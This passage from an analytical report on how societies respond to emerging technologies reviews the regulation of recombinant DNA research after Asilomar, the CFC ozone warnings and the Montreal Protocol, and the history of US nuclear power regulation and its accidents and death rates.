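In June 1977 specialists met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting recombinant DNA could not make it cause disease. By early 1978 Berg could count more than 250 studies with no indication of harm to people or the environment. In December 1978, after a public hearing and two rounds of comment, NIH lowered the containment level for most experiments and exempted the safest ones. It also required at least six of the 25 voting members of its advisory committee to have expertise in fields such as law, ethics or public health, and each local safety committee to include two people from outside the institution. NIH then adjusted the rules about every three months, and in January 1980 it moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern.

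The Falmouth conclusion is the best of this evidence, because it rests on what K-12 can and cannot do, but it covers only one strain. The clean record up to 1978 is weaker evidence, because researchers were using containment and avoiding the experiments they feared most. The signatories of the 1974 letter had also imagined colleagues using many strains of *E. coli*, including some that thrive in people. The record after 1978 is more convincing, because laboratories did far more work with far fewer precautions and still no harm resulted. By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms, and Talbot, an NIH official, reported that nobody had demonstrated an actual hazard. Biologists also learned that DNA often moves between species in nature, so the new combinations were less strange than they had seemed.

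NIH kept the rules. Distillations reports that they stopped being mandatory in 1981, but Talbot (1983) and the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026) both describe them as mandatory for institutions with NIH funding. Some experiments still need approval from both NIH and a local committee before they begin.

### Scoring the case

| | Recombinant DNA research in the United States |
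|---|---|
| First qualified warning | 1973 (privately, 1971) |
| Sustained public controversy | Summer 1976 |
| First binding rule | June 1976 (interim rules, February 1975) |
| Wide use | About 1980 |
| Accepted evidence of large harm | None |
| Hazard outcome | No known case of the feared harm |
| Benefit outcome | Nearly all kept, after some delay |
| Attribution | Hazard probably very small anyway |

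Pollack made his objection to Berg, who was in effect the maker, so by the standard applied to thalidomide the warning dates from the Gordon Conference letter. Wide use is harder to date, but by 1980 NIH was funding more than 1,000 recombinant DNA projects, which makes the technique an ordinary laboratory practice by then. If wide use began in 1980, the warning came about seven years earlier, and the controversy and the binding rule each came about four years earlier. Moving wide use back to 1978 would shorten these lead times to about five and two years, but all three events would still precede it.

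Recombinant DNA research therefore received early attention by every measure, and it turned out well on both hazard and benefit. But it is hard to attribute the good outcome to the early attention. Watson later called the whole affair "hopelessly overblown", and if the danger was close to nil, the rules had almost nothing to prevent.

Fredrickson argues that nobody should judge the conference by the later absence of harm, since the participants could not have known that no harm would follow. That is a fair way to judge whether they acted reasonably in 1975, and a small chance of a disaster can justify a pause even if the disaster never comes. But the absence of harm does matter when judging whether their rules kept the harm small.

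People also dispute whether they should have known better. Two British scientists presented evidence at Asilomar that K-12 rarely passes plasmids to other gut bacteria, and one working group's report included similar calculations, but the debate moved too fast for people to digest them. One of the two, Ephraim Anderson, asked that group's members to raise their hands if they had experience handling germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little. If more specialists in infectious disease had taken part, the Falmouth conclusion might have come a year or two earlier.

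Grace thinks the precautions would have helped if the danger had been real, but doubts that they would have been enough in the worst cases. If a dangerous organism would otherwise escape about once a month, safety procedures that halve the chance also halve the damage from a germ that causes stomach aches, but they delay a germ that could destroy civilisation by only about a month. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed. And many of the scientists badly wanted to continue their work and avoid regulation, so it is unclear whether they would have shut down a whole field on just a suspicion of moderate danger.

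Defenders of Asilomar reply that the caution held back little research and brought real benefits. The pause covered a few types of experiment and lasted about seven months, and the strictest rules lasted less than four years. Through these precautions, biologists learned to handle microbes properly. Before the controversy, some had sucked up virus cultures by mouth through a glass tube, with only a plug of cotton wool for protection. Berg believed that scientists also earned public trust by raising the danger themselves, and the organiser David Baltimore said that things "would have been a lot worse" without the conference.

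Better laboratory safety is the most solid of these gains, because it was useful whether or not recombinant DNA was dangerous. The evidence on trust is mixed. The angriest public arguments came after Asilomar, and in 1977 Berg described the experience as "nightmarish and disastrous". Still, Congress passed no law, so NIH could loosen the rules as the evidence came in, and the research flourished.

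### What Asilomar left out

The conference dealt with the risk of accidents. Its organisers deliberately kept biological weapons and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda, although one working group recommended an international treaty against military uses. Robert Sinsheimer, a molecular biologist who attended, complained the same year that nobody had explicitly considered the wider social and ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025, a French site critical of genetic engineering). The historian Charles Weiner wrote that the meeting was about "the means, not the ends" (quoted in GMWatch, 2025, a campaign site). The conference gave little more attention to the release of modified organisms into the environment. The organisers warned that large-scale use in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems later and called for research before it began, but they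 left the release of modified crops to later debate.

A narrow agenda probably made agreement possible in four days, but it also limits what the case can show. Airlocks and weakened bacteria protect people from a careless scientist, but not from one who wants to cause an epidemic. In *Generic Lessons Learned About Societal Responses to Emerging Technologies*, Stern, Wilbanks and colleagues (2009) describe deliberate misuse as a serious newer challenge for the life sciences. Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms were still more promising as weapons than artificial ones, and that worry about recombinant weapons had probably distracted people from natural ones. If he was right, leaving deliberate misuse off the agenda had done little harm by 2015, but only because recombinant weapons were hard to make well, since the Asilomar rules did nothing to stop anyone from trying.

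### The reassessment in 2025

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar to mark the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference. The programme covered much of what the original organisers had excluded. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists five themes, including biological weapons, the combination of AI with biotechnology, synthetic cells, and the use of engineered organisms outside the laboratory. Participants drafted statements called "entreaties" and chose whether to sign them. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that 27 have since been released.

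Some of the entreaties concern mirror life, a proposed kind of organism whose molecules would be mirror images of those in all known living things. Some biologists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise it. As in 1974, scientists are warning about something before it has hurt anyone, but they are less united about what to do. One participant, writing for NC State University, said that what emerged from the meeting "was not consensus". The 1975 statement became a set of interim rules within a day because a single funder was ready to adopt it. The entreaties had no such funder and were much broader in scope.

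Critics doubt that the original meeting should be a model. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, argues that letting scientists govern themselves protected their independence for a while but eventually produced "reactive distrust". Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) describes the 1975 scientists as performing responsibility by publicly announcing their own restraint before anyone could impose it. The fear of regulation that the lawyers stirred up fits that description well. But a self-interested promise can still be useful, and NIH turned this one into a condition of funding that outsiders could inspect and change.

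That condition worked partly because few people could do the research and most of them needed public money. One person at the anniversary told Michigan Public (2025) that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that another meeting like the first is hard to imagine, and that the stakes are much higher. The original rules still apply to laboratories at institutions with NIH funding, where the feared accident has not happened in fifty years. They were never meant to stop deliberate misuse, and a private laboratory with no NIH money can legally ignore them unless another law applies. The outcome is still "unknown" for misuse and for newer possibilities such as mirror life.

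## CFCs and the ozone layer

Millions of households already owned products containing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the time anyone suspected the gases of causing harm, whereas biologists warned about recombinant DNA when only a few laboratories could make it. Chemists working for General Motors developed CFCs around 1930 to replace refrigerants that could catch fire, corrode pipes or poison people. Visionlearning, a science education site, reports that Freon, DuPont's brand of CFCs, had 15 per cent of the refrigerant market by 1938, and that annual sales of spray cans with CFC propellants had reached 2.3 billion by 1968. Manufacturers also used the gases to make plastic foam and clean electronic parts.

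CFCs were good at all these jobs because they react with almost nothing, which is also why they are dangerous. As Rowland and Molina (1975), in *Chlorofluoromethanes in the environment*, point out, the gases are chemically inert and barely dissolve in water. Rain does not wash them out, so over the years they drift up into the stratosphere, the layer of air above the weather. Most of the world's ozone is there, and it absorbs much of the ultraviolet light that would otherwise burn skin and damage eyes and crops. High in the stratosphere this light is strong enough to break a CFC molecule apart. For the common refrigerant CFC-12, the reactions are:

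CCl₂F₂ + ultraviolet light → CClF₂ + Cl

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

In the second reaction, a chlorine atom (Cl) destroys an ozone molecule (O₃). The third reaction frees the chlorine, which can then destroy another ozone molecule. Chlorine is therefore a catalyst, a substance that speeds up a reaction without being used up. A teaching page from Columbia University estimates that each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, so gases that make up only a few billionths of the air can thin the whole ozone layer.

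### Spray cans first

In June 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, warned in *Nature* that CFCs would destroy ozone. Nobody had measured any loss at the time. They based their paper, *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, on laboratory chemistry and the amount of gas that industry was releasing. Two other scientists, Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone, had suggested the same year that chlorine could destroy ozone. Molina and Rowland showed that CFCs would be a large source of chlorine.

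American newspapers began covering the story that autumn, and Congress held hearings in December. Most people needed a refrigerator, but they could easily replace a spray deodorant with a roll-on, and many did. One large manufacturer, Johnson Wax, stopped using CFC propellants in 1975, and Oregon passed a law against them the same year. In 1978 federal agencies banned CFCs from nearly all spray cans in the United States. Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans around the same time.

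The bans owed a lot to public pressure. Scientists gave the public a reason to worry, but the public targeted spray cans because they used a large share of the CFCs and were the easiest use to give up. It was still remarkable for a government to ban a profitable product because of damage that nobody had yet observed. The bans are a better example of early action than the recombinant DNA rules because the hazard from CFCs turned out to be real.

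Then progress stopped. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed limits on the other uses of CFCs, but the Reagan administration, which took office the next year, let the proposal lapse. Many Americans thought the spray-can ban had solved the problem. The scientific case also seemed to be weakening. In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences had estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 per cent. Meanwhile the use of CFCs in refrigeration, foam and cleaning kept growing, and most countries had never banned the spray cans. An observer in 1984 might reasonably have called the warnings about CFCs a false alarm, or at least exaggerated.

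### Vienna, the hole and Montreal

Governments had been negotiating through the United Nations since the early 1980s. The United States and its allies had already banned CFC spray cans and wanted other countries to do the same. The European Community, whose factories had spare capacity, preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have restricted it little for years. Neither side gave way, so the treaty they signed on 22 March 1985, the Vienna Convention, committed its members to research and to "appropriate measures" but set no limit on any gas.

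Two months later, three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin, reported that ozone over their station at Halley Bay was disappearing every spring. By 1984 the October level had fallen more than 30 per cent below its earlier average. NASA's satellite data soon showed that the loss extended over all of Antarctica.

Nobody had predicted the ozone hole. The 1974 theory implied a slow thinning over many decades, mostly at high altitude, but the hole appeared suddenly, lower down, and only over Antarctica in spring. Researchers later traced it to the extreme cold of the polar winter, when strong winds called the polar vortex trap air over Antarctica and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form even in the dry stratosphere. On the surfaces of the cloud particles, chlorine compounds that normally don't react with ozone turn into forms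 that destroy it once sunlight returns in spring. Molina and Rowland had correctly identified the chemical and the kind of damage, but not where or how fast the worst damage would occur. Their warning was one of the best on record, and it was still limited by the early ignorance that Collingridge described.

The hole made the next round of negotiations more urgent, although scientists still disagreed about its cause, and some thought changes in the winds could explain it. In July, the UN's environment programme circulated UNEP's *Seventh Revised Draft Protocol* (1987). Its title still had brackets around the words "and other ozone-depleting substances", because the parties had not agreed whether the treaty would cover anything besides CFCs. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, about two weeks before researchers announced the results of flights into the hole, which showed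 ozone vanishing where chlorine monoxide (ClO) was most abundant.

### What the first treaty required

People often describe the Montreal Protocol as a ban on CFCs. The original text, which Britain published as the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), was much weaker. It came into force on 1 January 1989 and required developed countries to:

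- keep their consumption of CFCs at or below the 1986 level from July 1989;
- cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993;
- cut it to 50 per cent from July 1998, unless a large majority voted not to;
- freeze their consumption of halons, related gases used in fire extinguishers, about three years after the treaty came into force.

The limits applied to a weighted total. For each group of gases, a country worked out:

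calculated consumption = sum of (production + imports − exports) × ozone-depleting potential

A gas's ozone-depleting potential is the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. A tonne of CFC-115, for example, counts as 0.6 tonnes of CFC-11. Each country could therefore choose which CFCs and uses to give up first, as long as the weighted total fell. This was more flexible than the American approach of banning one product.

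Other clauses were concessions to get governments to sign. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the gases per person could delay every step by ten years. Countries that made the gases could exceed their production limits to supply these developing countries, so in 1998 a producing country could still have been making 65 per cent as much as in 1986. The European Community's members could meet the consumption limits jointly. A country could also count factories it was already building if its national legislation had included them before 1987, which suited the Soviet Union and its five-year plan.

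The negotiators were tougher on countries that stayed out. Within a year of the treaty taking effect, members had to stop importing the gases from any country that had neither joined nor followed the rules. Restrictions on products containing the gases were to come later. A country could therefore no longer hope to win customers from members by refusing to sign.

The Montreal Protocol would probably have failed if nobody had changed it. CFC-12 lasts for about a century in the air, so even after emissions had halved, factories and old equipment would have added the gas faster than it broke down, and chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising. But the treaty required experts to review the limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that. If two-thirds of the members, representing at least half of total consumption, then voted for deeper cuts in the listed gases, the new limits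 would bind all members, including those who had voted against them.

The members soon used this power. In 1988 an international panel reported that CFCs were the main cause of the ozone hole and that ozone was also thinning over the populated north. DuPont, the largest producer, announced that it would stop making CFCs. At a meeting in London in 1990, the members agreed to end CFC production in developed countries by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer ones. They also moved the start of the 50 per cent limit forward by three and a half years, to 1995, according to the revised text in a compendium by the US Marine Mammal Commission. In 1992 they moved the end date forward to 1996. By 2010 CFCs were banned worldwide for uses that release them into the air.

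New measurements drove most of this tightening, though industry's discovery of substitutes also helped. The ozone negotiators made their rules stricter as the evidence grew more worrying, whereas NIH had relaxed its recombinant DNA rules when the evidence was reassuring. In both cases, requiring someone to keep checking the rules mattered more than getting them right the first time.

### The world avoided

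There is an unusually good estimate of what would have happened without rules on CFCs. *What would have happened to the ozone layer* (Newman, Oman et al., 2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting substances and production grew by 3 per cent a year. The model calculated atmospheric chemistry, winds and heating together, so ozone loss could change temperatures and air currents, which could in turn change the ozone.

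In the simulation, 17 per cent of the world's ozone was gone by 2020 and 67 per cent by 2065, compared with 1980. The polar holes lasted all year instead of closing after spring. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053 and then fell almost to zero within five years, because the air there had become cold enough for the reactions that now occur over Antarctica. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes, where much of the world's population lives.

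These figures depend on the assumption that production keeps growing by 3 per cent a year whatever happens. At that rate it doubles roughly every 23 years, so factories would be making nearly four times as much in 2065 as in 2020. But people would have noticed the damage long before then, and some governments would have acted even without a treaty. The 2065 figure is therefore best read as the harm the industry could have done if nobody had ever stopped it. The 2020 figure relies on much less extrapolation. However, some American consumers and firms had given up spray cans before any federal ban, and the simulation counts that change as an effect of the rules.

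Measurements of the real atmosphere support the main conclusion. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025), ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen since about 2000 a third of the way back to their level before the hole. They probably would not have fallen if countries had kept making CFCs. Stolarski, who worked on the simulation, told NASA Earth Observatory that he had not expected the treaty to work as well as it did, and attributed this to being "pretty naive about the politics".

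### The ozone layer in 2026

The ozone hole still opens every year, and in 2026 it was large. NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, reported with NASA that the hole covered an average of 25 million square kilometres between 7 September and 13 October, more than twice the area of the United States. It was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. The agencies attributed its size to especially weak large-scale atmospheric waves in August and September. These waves usually rise and disturb the polar vortex. Because they were weak, the vortex stayed unusually large, and the area cold enough for rapid ozone loss was larger too.

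They still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century. Paul Newman, who led the simulation described above, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger, an increase of more than a tenth, if chemical levels had been as high as in 2000. The Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty, pointed out that ozone loss inside the hole was also less severe than in the record years.

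The slow decline of ozone-depleting chemicals is better evidence of whether the treaty worked than the size of the ozone hole in any single year. The 2025 hole averaged only 18.7 million square kilometres, and WMO (2026) ranked it among the weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was a third larger, although the amount of chlorine in the stratosphere had hardly changed.

According to the UN's latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, ozone is projected to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if countries keep to their policies. The next assessment's main report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) page.

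The treaty exempts from its limits ozone-depleting substances that factories use as feedstock, meaning as ingredients for other chemicals. In the 1990s this seemed harmless, because the treaty's technical advisers estimated that well-run plants leaked about 0.5 per cent of what they made and expected feedstock use to decline. *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) reports that feedstock use instead rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, and that the typical leak is about 3.6 per cent.

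After 2010 the world was supposed to have stopped all uses of carbon tetrachloride that release it, but air monitoring stations kept detecting emissions of tens of thousands of tonnes a year. Old landfills, by-products from plastics factories and leakage of 0.5 per cent of production could not account for them. Researchers eventually concluded that about 4.3 per cent of production was escaping. Some of the demand for carbon tetrachloride results from the treaty's success, because manufacturers use it to make newer refrigerants that do less damage to the climate. Other feedstock chemicals go into non-stick coatings and a plastic for electric-car batteries.

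Reimann and colleagues then projected three scenarios. If leaks continue at today's rates, ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine over the mid-latitudes will return to their 1980 level in 2073. If leaks fall to 0.5 per cent, the return comes in 2066, and with no leaks it comes in 2065. The delay is about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. These dates are for the chemicals rather than for ozone itself, so they do not contradict the 2040 estimate. They depend on guesses about demand decades from now, and if every feedstock kept growing until 2050 as it has recently, the delay would be well over ten years. Nearly all the benefit comes from reducing leaks to 0.5 per cent, the level the advisers originally thought normal, so fixing the problem should not require giving up the products.

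This failure is small compared with the harm that the treaty prevented, but the treaty's members may be slow to correct it. The carbon tetrachloride leaks were discovered only because somebody was measuring the air. At their meeting in Kigali in November 2026, the members agreed on $695 million for the fund that helps developing countries, but the Ozone Secretariat reports that they could not agree on how to expand air monitoring in regions with few stations, or on measures against illegal trade.

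### Scoring the case

| | CFCs |
|---|---|
| First qualified warning | June 1974 |
| Sustained public controversy | Late 1974 |
| First binding rule | 1975 in Oregon, 1978 nationally, 1989 by treaty |
| Wide use | 1968 at the latest |
| Accepted evidence of large harm | About 1988 (hole reported in 1985) |
| Hazard outcome | Serious damage, but far worse avoided |
| Benefit outcome | Nearly all kept |
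| Attribution | Rules caused most of the good outcome |

A 15 per cent share of the refrigerant market in 1938 is too small to count as wide use, but 2.3 billion spray cans in 1968 is more than enough. Even if wide use is dated to 1968, the warning came six years later, in 1974, and the first national ban ten years later, in 1978. But the warning came about fourteen years before evidence of large harm was accepted, and the ban about ten years before. If the 1985 report of the ozone hole is counted as that evidence, the gaps are eleven and seven years.

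CFCs therefore count against the idea that a society must worry about a technology before it spreads. Industry had decades to build factories and win customers, yet governments still got rid of the gases, and people kept their refrigerators and spray cans. The case better supports the idea that attention should come before the harm is obvious, although thirteen years passed between the warning and the treaty. Governments moved with the speed that surprised MIRI researcher Jonah Sinick only in the last two of those years, after scientists discovered the ozone hole. CFCs stay in the air so long that some of what factories released during the stall of the early 1980s is still destroying ozone.

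The early alarm probably helped most by prompting research. After 1974, governments and industry paid for a decade of work on chlorine in the stratosphere, so when the ozone hole appeared, scientists already suspected chlorine from CFCs and had many of the instruments needed to test this. They established the main cause in about three years. Without Molina and Rowland's work, the British team would have found the same hole, but nobody would have known what to ban. Public anger led to the spray-can bans within four years, but it had mostly faded by the time governments had to deal with refrigerators, foam and solvents.

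## Nuclear power

American law required companies to get a licence for a civil nuclear reactor before any of them had built one, when hardly anyone was protesting against reactors. The public outcry came about fifteen years later, whereas the outcry over CFCs came before the rules.

A reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam, which drives a turbine. The fragments of the split atoms are highly radioactive and keep giving off heat after operators shut the reactor down. If the cooling fails, the fuel can melt, and if the building around it doesn't hold, radioactive material escapes. The people who built the first power reactors knew what kind of harm to guard against, unlike the chemists who developed CFCs. *Nuclear Risk, Radiation Protection, and International Regulation* (Lindee, Rentetzi and Creager, 2025) describes numerous medical reports on the danger of radiation from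 the first two decades of the twentieth century, and deadly bone cancers among women who had painted watch dials with radium and shaped the brushes with their lips. In 1946 the American committee that set exposure limits stopped calling them "tolerance" doses, because its members no longer thought any dose was certain to be safe.

### One agency with two jobs

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the American government a near monopoly on nuclear technology and created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) to run it, mainly for weapons. A second Atomic Energy Act, in 1954, let private companies build reactors. During more than six months of debate over the second act, Congress fought over whether private firms should profit from technology that taxpayers had paid for (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986, *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984*), and safety was not the main issue.

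The 1954 Act required the AEC both to encourage nuclear power and to protect the public from it. A company needed a permit to build a reactor and then a licence to run it. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), written for the AEC's successor, concludes that one agency could not do both jobs well. Commissioners more readily assumed that engineers would solve the safety problems than that anyone would build reactors. One of them, Willard Libby, feared in 1955 that nuclear power would be "killed aborning by unnecessary regulation".

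In 1956 a group of power companies applied to build a fast breeder, a reactor meant to produce more fuel than it uses, within 30 miles of both Detroit and Toledo. The AEC's panel of outside safety experts said there was not enough information to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The AEC's chairman had already agreed to attend the ground-breaking ceremony, and the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one. They also refused to show the governor of Michigan the panel's report.

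Members of Congress were furious, and in 1957 they passed a law that made the panel's reports public and required a hearing on every reactor application. The same law gave reactor owners $500 million of government insurance. Private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and General Electric had threatened to stop work on a plant unless the government added more.

The few polls from this period found that Americans liked nuclear power, and the press was enthusiastic. Public concern therefore had little influence on the early rules. Officials wrote them because they knew that radiation was dangerous and that one bad accident could ruin the industry.

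### How the opposition grew

Americans became more afraid of radiation in the late 1950s, when weapons tests were dropping radioactive fallout on populated areas and scientists disagreed in public about how harmful it was. The first widespread objections to nuclear power plants followed. In 1963 and 1964, protesters helped stop one reactor planned for the middle of New York City and another near the San Andreas fault in California.

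Meanwhile, utilities were rushing to buy reactors. They ordered 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967, many of them at least four times as large as any that engineers had experience running. Between 1965 and 1970, the AEC's regulatory staff grew by about half, while its caseload grew by about 600 per cent.

Larger reactors created a new danger. Experts had been confident that the containment building, the heavy structure around a reactor, would hold even if the fuel melted. In 1967 an AEC task force reported that it might not. Safety now depended on the emergency cooling system, which was supposed to flood an overheating core with water. In tests on a small, electrically heated model in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency water ran out through the break in the system without reaching the core.

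The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, but the AEC made things worse by trying to hide the results, even from Congress. After the results came out, critics called for all eleven operating plants to shut down. The AEC held 135 days of hearings and made some small but important changes to its cooling rules.

During the same period, environmentalists also objected to the hot water that power plants released into rivers. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at an AEC-funded laboratory, calculated that if every American received the permitted dose of radiation, there would be 17,000 extra cancers a year. They later raised the figure to 32,000. Most radiation experts disagreed, partly because the whole country could not receive a dose that the rules allowed only at a plant's boundary. Even so, the AEC proposed in 1971 to cut the permitted releases about a hundredfold.

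By 1974 both supporters and critics of nuclear power wanted to separate the promotion of the industry from its regulation. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which opened in January 1975. The reform came twenty years after the law that had combined the two jobs, by which time utilities had already ordered most of the large plants.

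Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973, and after 1978 they placed no new orders for decades. In their 2009 review for Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Stern and colleagues consider two explanations for the growth of opposition. One is that people transferred their dread of the bomb and its fallout to power stations, especially once the test-ban treaties had made fallout less of a worry. The other is that people learned that reactors and their waste posed real risks, and reasonably wanted to slow down until someone had dealt with those risks. Stern and colleagues think that the evidence tends to support the second, but that dread may have made people pay special attention to nuclear risks.

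The timing fits this judgment. Opposition to reactors grew as people learned about particular problems, some of which the AEC had hidden. If fear of the bomb had been enough, reactors should already have been unpopular in the 1950s, when the arms race was new and terrifying. But the fallout debate came just before the first protests, so the two explanations are hard to separate completely. Even a reasonable response to news about reactors could lead to a bad choice between energy sources, because coal smoke was killing people without causing a comparable scandal.

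### Three accidents

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water escaped. The emergency system started correctly, but the operators misunderstood what was happening and reduced its flow to a trickle. About half of the core melted. The containment building held, and less than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies over the next two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

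The long debate about emergency cooling had concentrated on a large pipe breaking. A small fault followed by human error caused the accident at Three Mile Island. The early attention to reactor safety had produced equipment that limited the damage, but it had missed the way the accident would start. After the accident, the NRC required better operator training, stationed more inspectors at plants and made utilities prepare evacuation plans.

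The accident at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 was far worse. Operators had turned off safety systems for a test when they lost control of the reactor, which exploded. The reactor was of a design in which the reaction sped up as cooling water turned to steam, and it had no containment building. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after staff at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the radiation. Meanwhile, children nearby were drinking contaminated milk. Our World in Data's *What was the death toll from Chernobyl and Fukushima?* uses UN findings to attribute about 4,800 cases of thyroid cancer to the accident, most of them treatable.

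As with thalidomide, comparing countries helps show what the rules achieved. Two reactors in different countries were severely damaged, and the one with a containment building released very little radiation. This is good evidence that containment protects people, although the reactors also differed in other ways.

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and at least one of its containment structures probably failed. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident and 2,313 to the stress and disruption of moving more than 160,000 people, though the evacuation deaths are hard to separate from the effects of the tsunami. The evacuation seems to have killed far more people than the radiation did, but nobody knows how many would have died if everyone had stayed.

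### Deaths per unit of electricity

To compare energy sources fairly, Our World in Data's *What are the safest and cleanest sources of energy?* divides the deaths each causes by the electricity it produces, in terawatt-hours. A terawatt-hour is about as much electricity as 150,000 people in the European Union use in a year. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly through air pollution, and gas about 3. Nuclear power causes about 0.03, assuming 433 deaths from Chernobyl and 2,314 from Fukushima.

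People disagree most about the Chernobyl figure. About 30 people died in the explosion or from radiation sickness soon after it. Almost all of the larger estimates come from a calculation rather than a count:

expected cancer deaths = collective dose × deaths per unit of dose

The collective dose is everyone's radiation dose added together, measured in person-sieverts. The calculation assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, so even a tiny dose carries a tiny risk. A tiny risk spread over hundreds of millions of people can add up to thousands of deaths.

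The best-known estimate of deaths from the Chernobyl accident is 4,000, from the United Nations press release *Chernobyl* (2005). Cardis, Krewski and colleagues (2018), in *The Cancer Burden from Chernobyl in Europe*, explain that it covers only the 600,000 people with the most exposure. Including about six million people in contaminated areas raises it to 9,000, and including most of Europe raises it to 16,000, with an uncertainty range of 6,700 to 38,000.

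WISE International, an anti-nuclear group, publicises an estimate of 40,000 deaths from Chernobyl, based on a collective dose of 400,000 person-sieverts and a risk of 0.1 deaths per person-sievert. The European figures from Cardis and colleagues imply a dose of about 285,000 person-sieverts and a risk a little over half as high. *Remembering Chornobyl* (2026), by the campaign group Beyond Nuclear International, cites a much higher estimate of up to 125,000 deaths among clean-up workers alone.

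The table adds the Fukushima deaths to each estimate and divides the total by the 96,876 terawatt-hours that reactors produced worldwide from 1965 to 2021.

| Chernobyl deaths | Whom the estimate covers | Nuclear deaths per terawatt-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 433 | Early deaths, later deaths among workers with radiation sickness, and childhood thyroid cancers | 0.03 |
| 4,000 | The 600,000 people with the most exposure | 0.07 |
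| 9,000 | About six million people in contaminated areas | 0.12 |
| 16,000 | Most of Europe | 0.19 |
| 40,000 | Europe, with a higher dose and risk | 0.44 |
| 125,000 | Clean-up workers alone | 1.31 |

Even by the highest estimate, nuclear power is less than half as deadly as gas and about a twentieth as deadly as coal. The fossil-fuel rates are probably too low for the world overall, because they come from European plants with good pollution controls. Our World in Data estimates that the true global rates could be four to nine times higher. But Our World in Data's nuclear figure excludes any harm from radiation in uranium mines, and a future accident could be worse than Chernobyl.

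Counting cancers will not settle the dispute over how much harm Chernobyl caused. A UN scientific committee expects no detectable harm to the general public, while Cardis and colleagues expect thousands of deaths but doubt that national statistics could ever reveal them. In *Chernobyl at 40 years* (2026), Robert Gale, a doctor who treated workers after the explosion, similarly argues that any increase beyond the thyroid cancers must be too small to detect among the billions of cancers that would have occurred anyway.

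The benefit of nuclear power depends on what it replaces. At Our World in Data's death rates, coal plants producing the same electricity as the world's reactors would have caused about 2.4 million deaths, and gas plants about 290,000. *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (Kharecha and Hansen, 2013) estimated that reactors prevented 1.84 million deaths between 1971 and 2009, assuming that mostly coal would have replaced them. Its death rates come from the same original research as Our World in Data's, so its estimate does not independently support those rates.

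Germany is a more direct test because it shut roughly half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschênes and Jha, 2019) used hourly power plant records to estimate how each plant would have run without the closures. It found that coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, and that the extra pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. The death toll depends on a model of how pollution affects health, but the switch to coal is visible in the plants' records.

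### Why reactors became expensive

Regulation added to the cost of reactors, and many people blame it for making them too expensive to build. Utilities had to install cooling towers, revise designs and, after Three Mile Island, wait while the NRC suspended new operating licences for about a year. The average review of a construction permit grew from about one year in 1965 to more than eighteen months in 1970. Part of that delay came from a shortage of reviewers, so hiring more could have shortened reviews without weakening any rule.

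The low prices of the 1960s are also a misleading baseline for measuring later increases. General Electric and Westinghouse lost hundreds of millions of dollars on the fixed-price plants they sold to create a market, so some of the later increase just brought prices up to the real cost. Engineers then enlarged their designs faster than they could learn from working plants. Utilities had similar trouble with very large coal plants, which nuclear regulators did not oversee, so nuclear rules cannot explain all the problems with large reactors.

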